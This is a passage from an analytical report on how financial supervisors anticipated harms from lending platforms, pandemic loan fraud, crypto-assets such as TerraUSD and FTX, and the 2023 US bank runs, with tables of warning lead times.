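The FCA began to regulate lending platforms on 1 April 2014, when the British market was still small. Until then, platforms had usually needed only a licence from the Office of Fair Trading for work such as administering debts. The FCA kept its first rules light so that the sector could grow and compete with banks, and promised to review them later. The government was also promoting the platforms, lending £60 million through one of them via its business bank and letting savers hold platform loans in a tax-free account.

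The FCA started its review in 2016 and published the results on 27 July 2018 in *Loan-based (‘peer-to-peer’) and investment-based crowdfunding platforms*. Many platforms had gone beyond introducing borrowers to lenders and now chose the loans and advertised a target return, so investors depended on the platform's skill at judging and pricing risk. Investors also depended on the platform staying in business, because it might have split one loan into so many small contracts that nobody could afford to collect on them individually.

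The review found poor practice in what platforms told investors and in how they charged, kept records and planned for their own closure. Losses had been low, but the FCA pointed out that the sector had never been through a downturn. It proposed minimum information for investors, proper controls on credit risk, stronger closure plans and limits on marketing. The FCA published the final rules on 4 June 2019 in a policy statement with the same title (FCA 2019).

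Eleven days earlier, the platform Lendy had gone into administration, a British form of insolvency. Lendy arranged loans to buy and develop property and had been running since 2012. When the FCA's regime began, Lendy received interim permission, which let existing firms keep operating while the FCA considered their applications. It applied for full authorisation in March 2016 and received it on 11 July 2018, sixteen days before the FCA published its review.

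The FCA knew that Lendy had problems. In *Lendy Ltd* (2019), a letter to a member of the House of Lords, FCA chief executive Andrew Bailey explained that staff had found faults in Lendy's governance and controls, and in what it told investors about some loans. Lendy had agreed to a plan to fix them, and an outside firm had reviewed all its loans. Bailey argued that refusing to authorise Lendy might have disrupted this work and left investors worse off.

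The FCA had also judged that Lendy should be able to withstand some defaults, partly because investors, rather than the platform, bear the losses on its loans. That may have been a fair view of the company, but it gave investors no reassurance about their own money. Credit Connect's *Lendy receives full FCA authorisation* (2018) quoted Lendy's chief executive calling the authorisation "a validation of our efforts" and reported that Lendy had 21,500 registered investors.

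By October 2018, two-thirds of Lendy's active loans, worth £112 million, were overdue (Hartley, 2019, *Peer-to-peer provider Lendy enters administration*). In November the FCA made Lendy report most payments above £5,000, and in January 2019 it put the firm on a watchlist with weekly reports. After receiving new intelligence in April, FCA staff visited at short notice and cut off the firm's access to its bank accounts. On 22 May the FCA told Lendy that it had asked a court to appoint provisional liquidators, and the firm entered administration two days later.

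When Lendy went into administration, investors had more than £160 million in its loans, at least £90 million of it in default (*Investors in limbo after Lendy goes into administration*, Alternative Credit Investor, 2019). The administrators later told investors to expect 57p or 58p in the pound.

The FCA authorised Lendy in July 2018, ten months before it failed, and critics concentrated on that decision. But by then Lendy was offering no new development loans and, according to Bailey, very little new money was coming in, so most of the losses were probably already in the loan book. The previous four years look worse for the FCA, because Lendy could take investors' money before the FCA had decided whether the firm was fit to do so.

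FundingSecure, an authorised platform like Lendy, failed in October 2019. The FCA has apologised for not doing enough when it assessed FundingSecure's application.

### The United States: securities law and the LendingClub episode

American supervisors applied existing law to lending platforms. LendingClub and Prosper sold investors notes whose payments depended on particular borrowers repaying. In November 2008 the SEC found that Prosper's notes were securities and ordered it to stop selling them without registration. Both companies suspended sales to new investors for several months while they registered. Once registered, they had to publish details of the loans behind their notes, along with their own financial statements. The SEC did not judge the quality of the loans, as it does not for other securities.

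Banks and investment funds gradually replaced small investors as the main source of money, and the industry began to call itself "marketplace lending". In May 2016 LendingClub announced that it had bought back $22 million of loans from an investor whose requirements they did not meet. An internal review found that somebody had altered data on the loans. The company also said that senior executives had held an undisclosed stake in a fund set up to invest in such loans. The chief executive and several others resigned.

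The sum involved in the LendingClub scandal was tiny, but the company depended on outside investors for almost everything it lent. Its operating loss grew from $5 million in 2015 to $156 million in 2016. Prosper had no part in the scandal, yet its loss rose from $29 million to $121 million. Other factors affected the market that year, so the scandal does not explain all of the increase in losses.

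Within days of LendingClub's announcement, the Treasury published *Opportunities and Challenges in Online Marketplace Lending*. The Treasury saw promise in cheaper credit for people and small businesses, but warned that the platforms had grown while interest rates were low and unemployment was falling, so nobody knew how their loans would perform in a recession. It recommended better protection for small-business borrowers, clearer information for borrowers and investors, and a standing group of agencies to monitor the sector. The Treasury identified the right weakness, but its recommendations were not binding.

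### Suspicious pandemic loans

In 2020 the US government created the Paycheck Protection Program, under which private lenders made loans to small businesses hit by Covid-19. The government guaranteed the loans and forgave them if the business spent the money on approved costs, mainly wages, so lenders had almost no reason to check borrowers. Lenders earned $36.2 billion in processing fees, according to CFO Dive. Fintech lenders' share of the loans rose from less than 5% in the first round, in April 2020, to more than 80% by May 2021.

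Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2021), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, examined 10.7 million of these loans from 4,902 lenders. They matched the loans against business registers, postal addresses, census counts of businesses and records from another relief programme. They flagged a loan if it had at least one of four suspicious features:

- the borrower claimed to be a company but did not appear in the business register
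- several borrowers gave the same home address
- pay per employee was far above the norm for that industry and area
- the borrower had reported a very different number of jobs to the other relief programme

None of these proves fraud, so the three economists looked for other signs of it. Flagged loans were more common at the $100,000 limit on the pay that counted for each employee, as one would expect if people were claiming the maximum. In some places, an industry received more loans than it had businesses. One example was 938 loans for crop farming in downtown Chicago, each for exactly $20,000. The economists also searched criminal records for a sample of 150,000 loans and found that fintech borrowers were more than 3.5 times as likely to have a felony record.

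The first version of the study counted 1.8 million questionable loans worth $76 billion. The total rose and then fell as the economists updated their data and methods. *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin* (Griffin, 2022) put it at 1.41 million loans worth $64.2 billion, or $117.3 billion on a looser definition. That means about 12% of all loans were questionable, compared with 23% of those from fintech lenders, according to McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*.

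The rate of suspicious Paycheck Protection Program loans among fintech lenders was four times as high in 2021 as at the start of the program, so the rush of the first weeks does not explain it well. Square and Intuit, two established fintech companies that already knew many of their customers, had some of the lowest rates of any lender, which suggests that online lending was not in itself the problem.

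The lenders objected. Cross River told American Banker that its fraud checks "far exceeded" the government's requirements, and Harvest said it had systems to catch fraud. Capital Plus complained that the study had counted loans that were never made, saying it had turned down more than 20% of the loans the government's website showed as approved.

The most detailed criticism came from Dominitz (2022), *Using Metrics of Potential Misreporting to Assess the Extent of PPP Fraud*. Blueacorn, a fintech company that worked with two of the lenders, paid for the paper. Dominitz argued that the flags fall unfairly on one-person businesses run from home. Of the businesses that came through Blueacorn, 99.8% reported a single job and more than 90% gave a home address. Later government data also left out nearly 120,000 of Blueacorn's loans, probably because lenders had cancelled them. Although fintech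 lenders made more than half of the flagged loans, traditional banks accounted for more than two-thirds of the money.

Dominitz was right that nobody knows how many flagged loans were fraudulent, and the study's totals changed with its method. But the gap between lenders looks real, because Griffin testified that fintech lenders had higher rates of flagged loans for every type of borrower, even after allowing for differences in the loans.

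The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, blames the government instead, because lenders would get their money whether or not they checked applicants. Its argument fits the study's findings quite well. The programme gave lenders little reason to check, and those with few existing customers and little reputation to lose seem to have checked least. In December 2022, nineteen months after lending ended, the Small Business Administration (SBA), which ran the programme, suspended Blueacorn and another company, Womply, and began investigating eight lenders.

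### The risks named in 2017

*FinTech credit* had described most of these weaknesses in May 2017. Some had already appeared at Ezubao and LendingClub, so identifying those took less foresight.

| Risk named in 2017 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Fees reward platforms for arranging bad loans | Strong support from the pandemic loans |
| Nobody has tested the credit models in a downturn | Still unclear, because governments supported borrowers through the 2020 recession |
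| Guarantees and easy withdrawal hide the risk | Guarantees were common in China before the failures |
| Investors lose confidence and stop lending | Happened in China from 2018 |
| Almost anyone can start a platform | Blueacorn did not exist before April 2020 |
| Fraud and cyber-attacks | Plenty of fraud, but no cyber-attack caused the failures described here |
| Platforms do not make enough money | LendingClub, Zopa and Funding Circle all later stopped taking small investors' money for loans |
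| Banks lose income or lower their standards to compete | No sign of it on a dangerous scale in Britain or the US |
| Credit dries up when the economy turns | No systemic crisis in either country |

Fears for the whole financial system proved excessive in Britain and the United States. Platform loans equalled only about 1.4% of British banks' lending to consumers and small businesses at the end of 2016. According to White & Case's *New UK peer-to-peer lending rules catch up with innovation* (2019), platforms arranged £6.7 billion of loans in the year to mid-2019, which was still little compared with bank lending. The basic model probably also limited the risk, because most investors could not withdraw at the same time.

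*FinTech credit* said that these dangers would arise only if platforms grew to a significant share of lending, and it did not estimate how likely that was. The concern also imposed little burden, since the report mainly asked for better data. The serious harm came from firms far too small to threaten the financial system, and it fell on their investors and on taxpayers.

### The five questions

| Question | Chinese platforms | Lendy | Pandemic loans through fintech lenders |
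|---|---|---|---|
| Did supervisors notice the technology? | Yes; the government promoted it | Yes, by 2014 | Yes |
| Did they name the way it could do harm? | Yes, in the rules of August 2016 | Yes, in July 2018 | Yes, for platforms in general, in May 2017 |
| Did they have data to watch it? | Poor; even the number of platforms was uncertain | Yes; the FCA had an outside review of every loan | Yes, but the SBA did not use it well |
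| Did they act before the harm? | Too late for Ezubao, but before the failures of 2018 | Yes, in small steps | No; checks stayed weak until lending ended |
| Would the action have limited it? | Only partly, because investors had already lent so much | Only slightly, for the same reason | No |
| Lead time | About two years for the failures of 2018 | Ten months | About three years |

Three years overstates the warning time for the pandemic loans. The 2017 warning came from central bankers and the FSB, but the Small Business Administration (SBA), which had little to do with either, ran the programme. The SBA's inspector general had flagged fraud in the programme by January 2021. Griffin and colleagues found suspicious features in a quarter of the loans that fintech lenders made in May 2021, the last month of lending.

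## Crypto-assets and the bank runs of 2023

Lending platforms had owners and offices, so a supervisor could usually find them and refuse them a licence. Bitcoin, which began in 2009, has no issuer. Its units are entries on a blockchain, a shared record that computers around the world keep synchronised. Thousands of other crypto-assets followed, along with exchanges for trading them. Some of these assets, called stablecoins, aim to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar.

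Each time officials assessed the crypto-asset market from 2012 to early 2022, they judged it too small or too separate to endanger the financial system. The stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed in May 2022, and the exchange FTX failed that November. In March 2023 three American banks collapsed or closed within five days, and two of them had relied heavily on crypto firms for deposits.

### The official view, 2012 to 2018

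The European Central Bank (ECB) published *Virtual currency schemes* in October 2012. In May of that year, all existing bitcoins were worth about $41 million. ECB staff had almost no reliable data and took much of their information from blogs and from the schemes' own operators. They thought these currencies could disturb the financial system mainly through swings in exchange rates, and they considered that unlikely. They concluded that trading was, "for the time being", too small and too detached from the real economy to matter. According to Finextra's *European Central Bank warns of virtual currency risks* (2012), they found that the risks fell only on users and recommended regular reviews in case usage grew.

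The staff anticipated later events well in one passage. They observed that nobody seemed able to borrow or lend in these currencies yet, but that banks might one day hold customers' bitcoins, pay interest on them and lend out more than they held in reserve. Crypto exchanges and lenders, rather than banks, later did much of this, and several of them failed in 2022.

China had already dealt with a simpler case. The company Tencent sold a token, Q-coin, for use in its own online services, but people had started paying each other and some shops with it. In June 2009 the authorities restricted Q-coins to Tencent's virtual goods. This was easy to do because a single company issued Q-coins, whereas bitcoin has no single issuer.

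In 2015, when there were around 500 virtual currencies, the European Central Bank published a second report titled *Virtual currency schemes*. Its conclusion was nearly the same as the first report's. According to Central Banking's *ECB revisits virtual currencies in new report*, the ECB saw no "material risks" to central banks' work unless use of the currencies spread.

In March 2018, after bitcoin's price had risen about twentyfold in a year and then fallen by more than half, G20 ministers asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to report on crypto-assets. FSB members concluded that crypto-assets posed no material threat to the global financial system "at this time", but they wanted close monitoring because the market was changing fast and the data were poor. The FSB's *Crypto-assets* (2018), published that July, lists the channels through which trouble could spread and the metrics members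 chose to monitor them.

| Channel | What the FSB chose to watch | Where the figures came from |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the market itself | Total value, growth, prices and volatility of the main crypto-assets; developments in countries outside the FSB | Public websites; the International Monetary Fund |
| Confidence, meaning losses that make people distrust other parts of finance | Market gossip and officials' impressions, with no number | Calls and meetings among members |
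| Wealth, meaning investors who lose money and then cut spending or sell other assets | Total value, new coin sales, money moving in and out, prices | Public websites |
| Financial firms' exposure | Trading in crypto derivatives, the firms that clear it and the deposits they take; banks' exposures to crypto | Clearing houses' public reports; the Basel Committee of bank supervisors |
| Payments | Wider use of crypto-assets to pay for things | A committee of central banks |
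| Comparisons | Volatility and correlation with gold, currencies and shares | Public sources |

The FSB acknowledged that this information was weak. Most of it was public data of uneven quality, and traders could fake prices and volumes, for example by buying from themselves. In October, the Financial Stability Board (2018) published a fuller analysis that reached the same judgment through the same channels.

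The framework measured crypto mainly from the outside, so it would not reveal whether an exchange still held its customers' coins, although IOSCO, the international body of securities supervisors, put custody on a list of matters it might examine. For the framework's item on banks, supervisors were trying to find out how much crypto banks held, and in May 2019 the Financial Stability Board still described reliable data on that as scarce. A bank that owned no crypto but took most of its dollar deposits from crypto firms could look safe on this measure.

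### Libra, 2019

On 18 June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a stablecoin it planned to launch in 2020 with more than two dozen partners, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. Bank deposits and short-term government debt in several currencies would back it. Facebook had more than two billion users, so Libra could have become a large private currency within months.

Libra drew a faster response than any other technology in this history. Within a month the G7 countries had a working group on stablecoins, and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, had told Congress that Libra could not go forward until Facebook dealt with serious concerns about privacy, money laundering, consumer protection and financial stability. In October the G7 group said that no global stablecoin should start operating until its sponsors had met the legal and supervisory requirements. PayPal, Visa and Mastercard left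 the project that month. Facebook and its remaining partners redesigned the coin and renamed it Diem, but never launched it. They sold the project's assets in January 2022 to the parent company of Silvergate, an American bank that served crypto firms.

Supervisors probably did stop Libra, though nobody knows what harm it would have done. They had unusual advantages because Facebook announced its plan long before the planned launch and needed partners that could not risk antagonizing their own supervisors. Supervisors did not have these advantages with stablecoins that started small and grew on crypto exchanges. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) issued recommendations for "global stablecoins" in October 2020, but the coins already in circulation were not yet large enough to count as global. Their total value rose from $5.6 billion at the start of 2020 to about $157 billion in December 2021,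 according to the FSB's *Assessment of Risks to Financial Stability from Crypto-assets* (2022).

### How a stablecoin run works

In 2021, the working group that the US government set up after the 1987 crash studied stablecoins with two bank supervisors. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Interagency Report on Stablecoins*, published on 1 November, explains how a loss of confidence can feed on itself. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an issuer has sold 100 million coins at $1 each. It keeps $30 million in cash and has lent $70 million to companies. The loans are sound, but would sell for only 90 cents on the dollar in a hurry.

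1. A rumour about the loans makes some holders sell their coins on an exchange, and the price slips to 98 cents.
2. Traders who have the right to redeem coins buy them at 98 cents and hand them to the issuer for $1. This pushes the price back up, but it uses up the issuer's cash.
3. After 30 million redemptions the cash is gone. The issuer has to sell the loans, which bring in $63 million.
4. The issuer has therefore had $93 million to repay 100 million coins. The first 93 million coins get a full dollar and the last 7 million get nothing, so anyone who expects others to redeem has a reason to go first, even if the rumour is false.
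5. The hurried sales lower the price of similar loans, which hurts other investors who own them. Holders of other stablecoins start to worry.

The officials also noted that no standard governed what stablecoin issuers kept in reserve. Some issuers could delay repayment for seven days or suspend it altogether, and some redeemed only large amounts, so most people had to sell their coins on an exchange. The agencies asked Congress to let only insured banks issue stablecoins for payments. Congress passed a stablecoin law in July 2025, with looser conditions on who could issue them.

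### TerraUSD, May 2022

In a footnote, the American officials excluded "algorithmic" stablecoins from their report because fewer people used them. These coins try to hold their value by means other than a promise of dollars. TerraUSD, from Terraform Labs, soon became the largest of them. Its total value was about $3 billion when the report came out and about $18 billion six months later.

TerraUSD had no cash behind it. Anyone could exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of a second token, Luna, which the system created on the spot. If TerraUSD slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy it, swap it for a dollar's worth of Luna, sell the Luna and make two cents. These trades reduced the supply of TerraUSD and pulled its price back up, as long as people wanted to buy the Luna.

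The number of new Luna created by a redemption depended on Luna's price. Redeeming $1 billion of TerraUSD created 12.5 million Luna at $80 each, but 12.5 billion at 8 cents. The extra Luna lowered the price, so the next redemption created even more. Redemptions could never pay out more in total than investors thought all Luna was worth. In early May 2022 that was about $28 billion, well above the $18 billion of TerraUSD outstanding. But people valued Luna mainly because they believed in TerraUSD, so any doubt about one reduced the value of the other. A fall of a little more than a third in Luna's value was enough to make full repayment impossible.

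Most holders had put their TerraUSD into Anchor, a lending programme that paid almost 20% a year and did not earn enough from borrowers to cover the interest. On 7 May large holders withdrew and sold, and the price slipped just below a dollar. By 9 May it was below 70 cents. A foundation linked to Terraform spent nearly all of its roughly $3 billion bitcoin reserve without restoring the price. The supply of Luna rose from about 350 million to 6.5 trillion in a week. By 13 May Luna was worth a tiny fraction of a cent and TerraUSD less than 20 cents. Investors in the two tokens lost about $40 billion.

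TerraUSD first lost its peg 187 days, or about six months, after the American report. Counting that as six months' warning is generous. The officials described runs in general and understood well that confidence could vanish, but the mechanism they laid out starts with doubts about reserves and ends with fire sales, and TerraUSD had hardly any reserves. A reader who followed the report closely would have inspected Tether, the largest stablecoin, which held loans to companies and survived 2022.

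A similar but smaller collapse had already happened in June 2021. The coin, Iron, depended partly on a token its own developers issued. The FSB cited the collapse in February 2022, but only in a footnote to a sentence about badly managed reserves.

The SEC came closest to seeing the danger early. In September 2021 it subpoenaed Do Kwon, Terraform's co-founder, over a different product. Its lawyers later argued in court that a trading firm had secretly bought TerraUSD to restore its price when it fell in May 2021, while Terraform credited its algorithm. A jury found Terraform and Kwon liable for fraud in April 2024. If the SEC had known about the purchases before TerraUSD collapsed, it would have had proof that the algorithm did not work under pressure.

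### FTX, November 2022

By 2022, FTX ran one of the world's largest crypto exchanges from the Bahamas. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned most of a trading firm, Alameda Research. Many customers who thought they were sending dollars to FTX were paying them into bank accounts that Alameda controlled. FTX's software closed other traders' positions when their losses grew too large, but it exempted Alameda. Alameda could therefore in effect borrow customers' money without their knowledge, and it spent billions of dollars of that money on its own trades, investments and debts.

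On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token that FTX had created. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, said it would sell its FTT. Customers tried to withdraw about $6 billion in three days. FTX halted withdrawals on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy on the 11th, about $8 billion short. In 2024 a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

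Several supervisors had been in contact with some part of the group.

| Supervisor | What it could see | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Securities Commission of The Bahamas | FTX Digital Markets, the local company it registered in 2021 | Alameda's use of customers' money |
| CFTC | LedgerX, a small derivatives exchange FTX had bought in 2021 | Everything outside LedgerX |
| Japan's Financial Services Agency | FTX Japan, which had to keep customers' assets separate | The parent company |
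| Cyprus's securities commission | FTX's European company | The parent company |
| FDIC, the US deposit insurer | Misleading claims about deposit insurance, which it ordered FTX's American arm to withdraw in August 2022 | The accounts |
| FCA | That FTX was serving British customers without authorisation, which it warned about in September 2022 | The accounts |

The missing money was in the gap between the main exchange and Alameda, and no supervisor was examining both, partly because of the law. In the United States, the SEC's authority over a token depends largely on whether the token is a security, and one consideration is whether buyers expect a profit. *FinTech Regulation in the United States* (Grennan, 2026) describes developers who adjust their designs to stay on the unregulated side. The CFTC had plenty of contact with FTX in 2022 because it was reviewing the company's application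 to offer trading with borrowed money through LedgerX, but it had no power to audit the exchange in the Bahamas.

Officials had described this danger in advance. In November 2021, a year before FTX halted withdrawals, the U.S. Treasury Department report pointed out that trading platforms could mix customers' stablecoins with their own and trade for themselves without disclosure, oversight or constraint, and it listed misappropriation among the risks. IOSCO had covered customers' assets and conflicts of interest at platforms in February 2020. But the American agencies said explicitly that their recommendations did not cover trading platforms, so the clearest warning of a failure like FTX's included no proposal to prevent it.

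The simple rule that firms must keep customers' assets separate from their own seems to have worked where it applied. LedgerX stayed solvent, with its customers' money intact, and FTX Japan began returning assets in February 2023. Customers of FTX's main exchange waited much longer. Most eventually got back the dollar value of their accounts as of November 2022, but they missed the gains from the strong recovery in crypto prices that followed.

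### How the trouble reached the banks

Silvergate, a California bank, had built its business on crypto firms that found it hard to open accounts elsewhere. At the end of September 2022, these firms held about $11.9 billion there, roughly nine-tenths of its deposits. After FTX failed, they took out about $8 billion. Silvergate sold bonds to pay them and lost about $750 million on the sales. On 8 March 2023, it announced that it would close and repay its depositors in full.

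The bonds lost value because the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates from almost zero to above 4.5% in a year. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth $100 when new bonds also pay 1.5%, but only about $80 when new ones pay 4%. A bank can ignore this loss if it keeps the bond until it matures, because the borrower still repays $100. Suppose a bank has $100 million of deposits and $10 million of its owners' money, and has put $60 million into such bonds. Its unrealised loss is $12 million. The bank survives if depositors stay, but if they leave and it has to sell everything, it loses all of the owners' money and $2 million of the depositors'.

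Many American banks were in this position, and Caglio, Dlugosz and Rezende, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, trace the stress of March 2023 to losses from the rapid rise in rates. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was an extreme case. It had about $209 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, and its customers were mostly technology start-ups and their investors. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds. At the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts, and its capital was about $16 billion. On 8 March 2023, the day Silvergate announced it would close, SVB said it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day, leaving the bank with a cash balance of minus $958 million, Fortune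 (2023) reported.

Crypto did not cause SVB's losses; if anything, SVB's failure harmed crypto. Circle, which issues the second-largest stablecoin, USD Coin, had $3.3 billion of its reserves at SVB. USD Coin dropped below 90 cents on 11 March and recovered only after the US government guaranteed SVB's deposits. The Financial Stability Board had noted a year earlier that Circle's reserves were entirely in cash and similar assets at regulated American institutions, which had made USD Coin look like a safe stablecoin. The American officials had at least mentioned, in another footnote, that deposit insurance might cover an issuer's reserves only up to $250,000.

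Signature Bank in New York is the hardest of the three to classify. Crypto firms supplied about a fifth of its deposits, and most of the rest came from ordinary businesses whose balances were far above the insured limit. Signature lost 20% of its deposits in a few hours on Friday 10 March, after SVB closed, and the state of New York shut it that Sunday. Barney Frank, a former congressman on Signature's board, said officials had wanted to send a message against crypto. New York's supervisor denied this and said the bank had been unable to supply reliable figures. The run began before the state stepped in, which supports the supervisor's account, but the bank's reputation for serving crypto firms probably made depositors panic sooner.

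### How fast the money left

St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* sets these runs beside earlier ones.

| Bank | Deposits that were insured | Deposits withdrawn | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | 15% | 30% | 10 days |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | 74% | 10% | 16 days |
| Wachovia, 2008 | 61% | 4.4% | 19 days |
| Silvergate, late 2022 | 11% | 52% | Possibly a week or less |
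| Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 | 6% | 25%, with another 62% due the next day | 1 day |
| Signature, March 2023 | 10% | 20%, with another 9% due the next business day | 1 day |
| First Republic, March 2023 | 32% | 57% | 7 to 14 days |

SVB lost deposits about a hundred times as fast as Wachovia had in 2008. Phones and social media must have helped, since a start-up's founder could read a warning and move millions of dollars within minutes, but the share of deposits that were insured also matters. Continental Illinois, where only 15% of deposits were insured, lost almost a third of its deposits in ten days in 1984, long before online banking. The two banks in 2008 had mostly insured depositors, who had less reason to run. At SVB, nearly all the money was uninsured and the depositors knew each other, often through the same few investment funds. SVB was unusually exposed and transfers had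 become nearly instant, and the table cannot separate the two effects. If AI agents start to move deposits for their owners, runs could become even faster.

### What examiners had flagged and what they had not imagined

The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own conduct seven weeks after SVB failed. It blamed the bank's managers first, then itself. Its supervisors had not fully grasped how vulnerable SVB was as it grew, and when they did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. SVB had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks.

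Supervisors did not issue SVB a formal finding on interest-rate risk until November 2022, four months before the bank failed, when most of the losses on its bonds had already occurred. CNBC (2023) reported testimony by Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, that supervisors had begun warning SVB about higher interest rates in November 2021, but the formal findings from late 2021 concerned liquidity, such as the bank's plans for raising cash in an emergency.

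Supervisors had not planned for a run this fast. A standard liquidity rule for the largest American banks assumes that up to 40% of ordinary uninsured business deposits might leave over 30 days. SVB was on course to lose 87% of all its deposits in two days. The Federal Reserve's stress tests did not help either, because SVB was not due to take one until 2024 and the main 2022 scenario assumed a recession with falling interest rates.

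SVB was also exempt from the liquidity rule, because the Federal Reserve had relaxed its requirements for banks of that size in 2019 after Congress changed the law. Under the older version, SVB would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022, and supervisors could have seen the shortfall months before the run. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the Federal Reserve's conclusion that tougher requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient. That seems right, because no ordinary stock of cash covers 87% of deposits.

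Barr also blamed a change in supervisory policy that made staff less assertive. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called these findings both the most interesting and the most nebulous in the review. They rest largely on interviews with staff, who had an obvious reason to say that their superiors had held them back. The Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledged other limits. Its staff wrote the review in about six weeks, already knew the outcome, and stopped at 8 March, the day before the run. Zahn (2023), in *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*, highlighted the failure to anticipate that SVB's collapse could threaten the wider system, which is probably the most serious omission.

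The FDIC reviewed its supervision of Signature and found that the bank had grown quickly on uninsured deposits without the basic controls to manage them. The bank's managers had often been slow to answer examiners' concerns and had failed to understand how trouble in the crypto industry could spread to their depositors. The FDIC admitted that it could have escalated sooner and that a shortage of examiners had delayed its work.

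Examiners had flagged weak liquidity planning at both Silvergate and Signature. The three federal bank supervisors first warned jointly about the link between crypto firms and bank deposits much later, on 3 January 2023, when Silvergate's depositors had already left. A second statement on 23 February, fifteen days before the run on Signature, dealt specifically with how quickly customers could withdraw such deposits.

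### Was the 2018 judgment right?

Taken literally, the FSB's 2018 judgment holds up well. Crypto-assets peaked at $2.6 trillion in November 2021, about 1% of the world's financial assets, and lost roughly two-thirds of that value over the next year. Share and bond markets kept working, and no major bank failed because it owned crypto. SVB and First Republic would very likely have failed even if bitcoin had never existed.

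Supervisors had also helped contain the losses. They had warned banks that crypto holdings were highly risky, and the SEC had refused to approve funds that held bitcoin directly. The losses fell mostly on crypto speculators. Stricter rules could have made the market look safer than it was and drawn in banks and pension funds before the crash.

But the statement was almost impossible to get wrong, because it covered only the present and gave no threshold at which its conclusion would change. The FSB came close to admitting this in February 2022, when it wrote that "inflection points" were hard to assess and that a small known exposure does not necessarily mean a small risk. The statement was also limited to global financial stability, which was not endangered when customers of TerraUSD and FTX lost billions. In 2018 the FSB had left consumer protection mainly to others, who often lacked the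 power to act. Warnings also reached few people. In a British survey that the FSB cited, only 10% of crypto investors remembered seeing one when they bought.

The bank failures are the stronger objection to the FSB's 2018 judgment, since these banks were already supervised. Crypto caused Silvergate's failure and contributed to Signature's. On 12 March 2023 the US government had to invoke a systemic risk exception to protect uninsured depositors at Signature and SVB. SVB was the main reason for the exception, so its use does not prove that the FSB was wrong about crypto. But the failures show that the FSB's framework looked for crypto risk among banks' assets when it should have looked at their liabilities. The 2018 judgment was right about the financial system as a whole, but it did not justify leaving customers or crypto-dependent banks without closer supervision.

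### The five questions

| Question | TerraUSD | FTX | Silvergate and Signature | Silicon Valley Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did supervisors notice the technology? | Yes, but they set this type of coin aside | Yes | Yes | Yes, though not how fast online withdrawals could be |
| Did they name the way it could do harm? | Runs in general, but not through a second token | Yes, in November 2021 at the latest | Only from January 2023 | Weak liquidity and rising rates, but not a run within two days |
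| Did they have data to watch it? | Token supplies were public; secret support for the price was not | No; each saw one part of the group | Yes, from examinations | Yes, from examinations |
| Did they act before the harm? | No | Only in places, with rules on separate custody | Too late for Silvergate; by statement for Signature | Yes, with warnings the bank did not heed in time |
| Would the action have limited it? | No | Yes, where the custody rules applied | Very little | Only partly, even if the bank had complied |
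| Lead time | Six months, counting the general warning | Twelve months from the clearest warning; 33 from IOSCO's report | None for Silvergate; about nine weeks for Signature | About sixteen months for liquidity, four for interest rates, none for the speed |

SVB had sixteen months of warning, the longest of any bank in this group, and the warning was confidential. Examiners could tell SVB's managers what was wrong, but depositors and other banks learned of it only after the failure, when the Federal Reserve, unusually, published its supervisory letters.

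## Which horizon-scanning practices worked

In thirteen cases, officials identified how harm could occur before it happened. Twelve come from the shocks already described, and the other is the year 2000 computer problem, whose date everybody knew.

| Case | First warning that named the mechanism | Date of harm | Lead time | Practice behind the warning | Action before the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
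| Stock market crash | March 1987 | October 1987 | About seven months | SEC inquiry into two earlier falls | Changes to expiry days only |
| Failures of exchange computers | 1989 | Various | Several years | Outside audit and the SEC's own policy review | Voluntary standards |
| Year 2000 problem | June 1996 | 1 January 2000 | Three and a half years | Joint statement by bank supervisors | Compulsory reports, tests and deadlines |
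| Flash crash | January 2010, as a question | May 2010 | Sixteen weeks at most | Public consultation | None that bore on it |
| Knight Capital | January 2010 | August 2012 | Two and a half years | Proposed rule | Binding rule, which Knight broke |
| Exchange-traded funds | June 2015, as a request for comments | August 2015 | Ten weeks at most | Public consultation | Price bands already in force |
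| Chinese lending platforms | August 2016 | From summer 2018 | About two years | Rule-making after a large fraud | Ban on guaranteed returns, too late for many |
| Lendy | July 2018 | May 2019 | Ten months | Review of existing rules | Closer monitoring |
| Pandemic loans | May 2017 | From April 2020 | Three years | Report by central bankers and the FSB | None by the agency in charge |
| TerraUSD | November 2021, for runs in general | May 2022 | Six months | Joint report by US agencies | None |
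| FTX | November 2021, less clearly in February 2020 | November 2022 | Twelve months from the clearer warning | Joint report by US agencies | Separate custody in a few places |
| Signature Bank | January 2023 | March 2023 | Nine weeks | Joint statement after FTX failed | Statements only |
| Silicon Valley Bank | November 2021, for liquidity | March 2023 | Sixteen months | Confidential examinations | Warnings the bank did not heed in time |

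Nobody gave such a warning about the race for trading speed after 2005, the absurd prices of some individual shares in May 2010, the sudden price swings in Treasury bonds in 2014 and sterling in 2016, or the run on Silvergate.

Six of the twelve warnings with a clear date came ten months or less before the harm. But a long lead time did not guarantee a good result, as the pandemic loans went wrong despite three years' notice. Every row in the table except the year 2000 problem starts from a harm that happened, so the table leaves out warnings that came to nothing.

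### Public consultations

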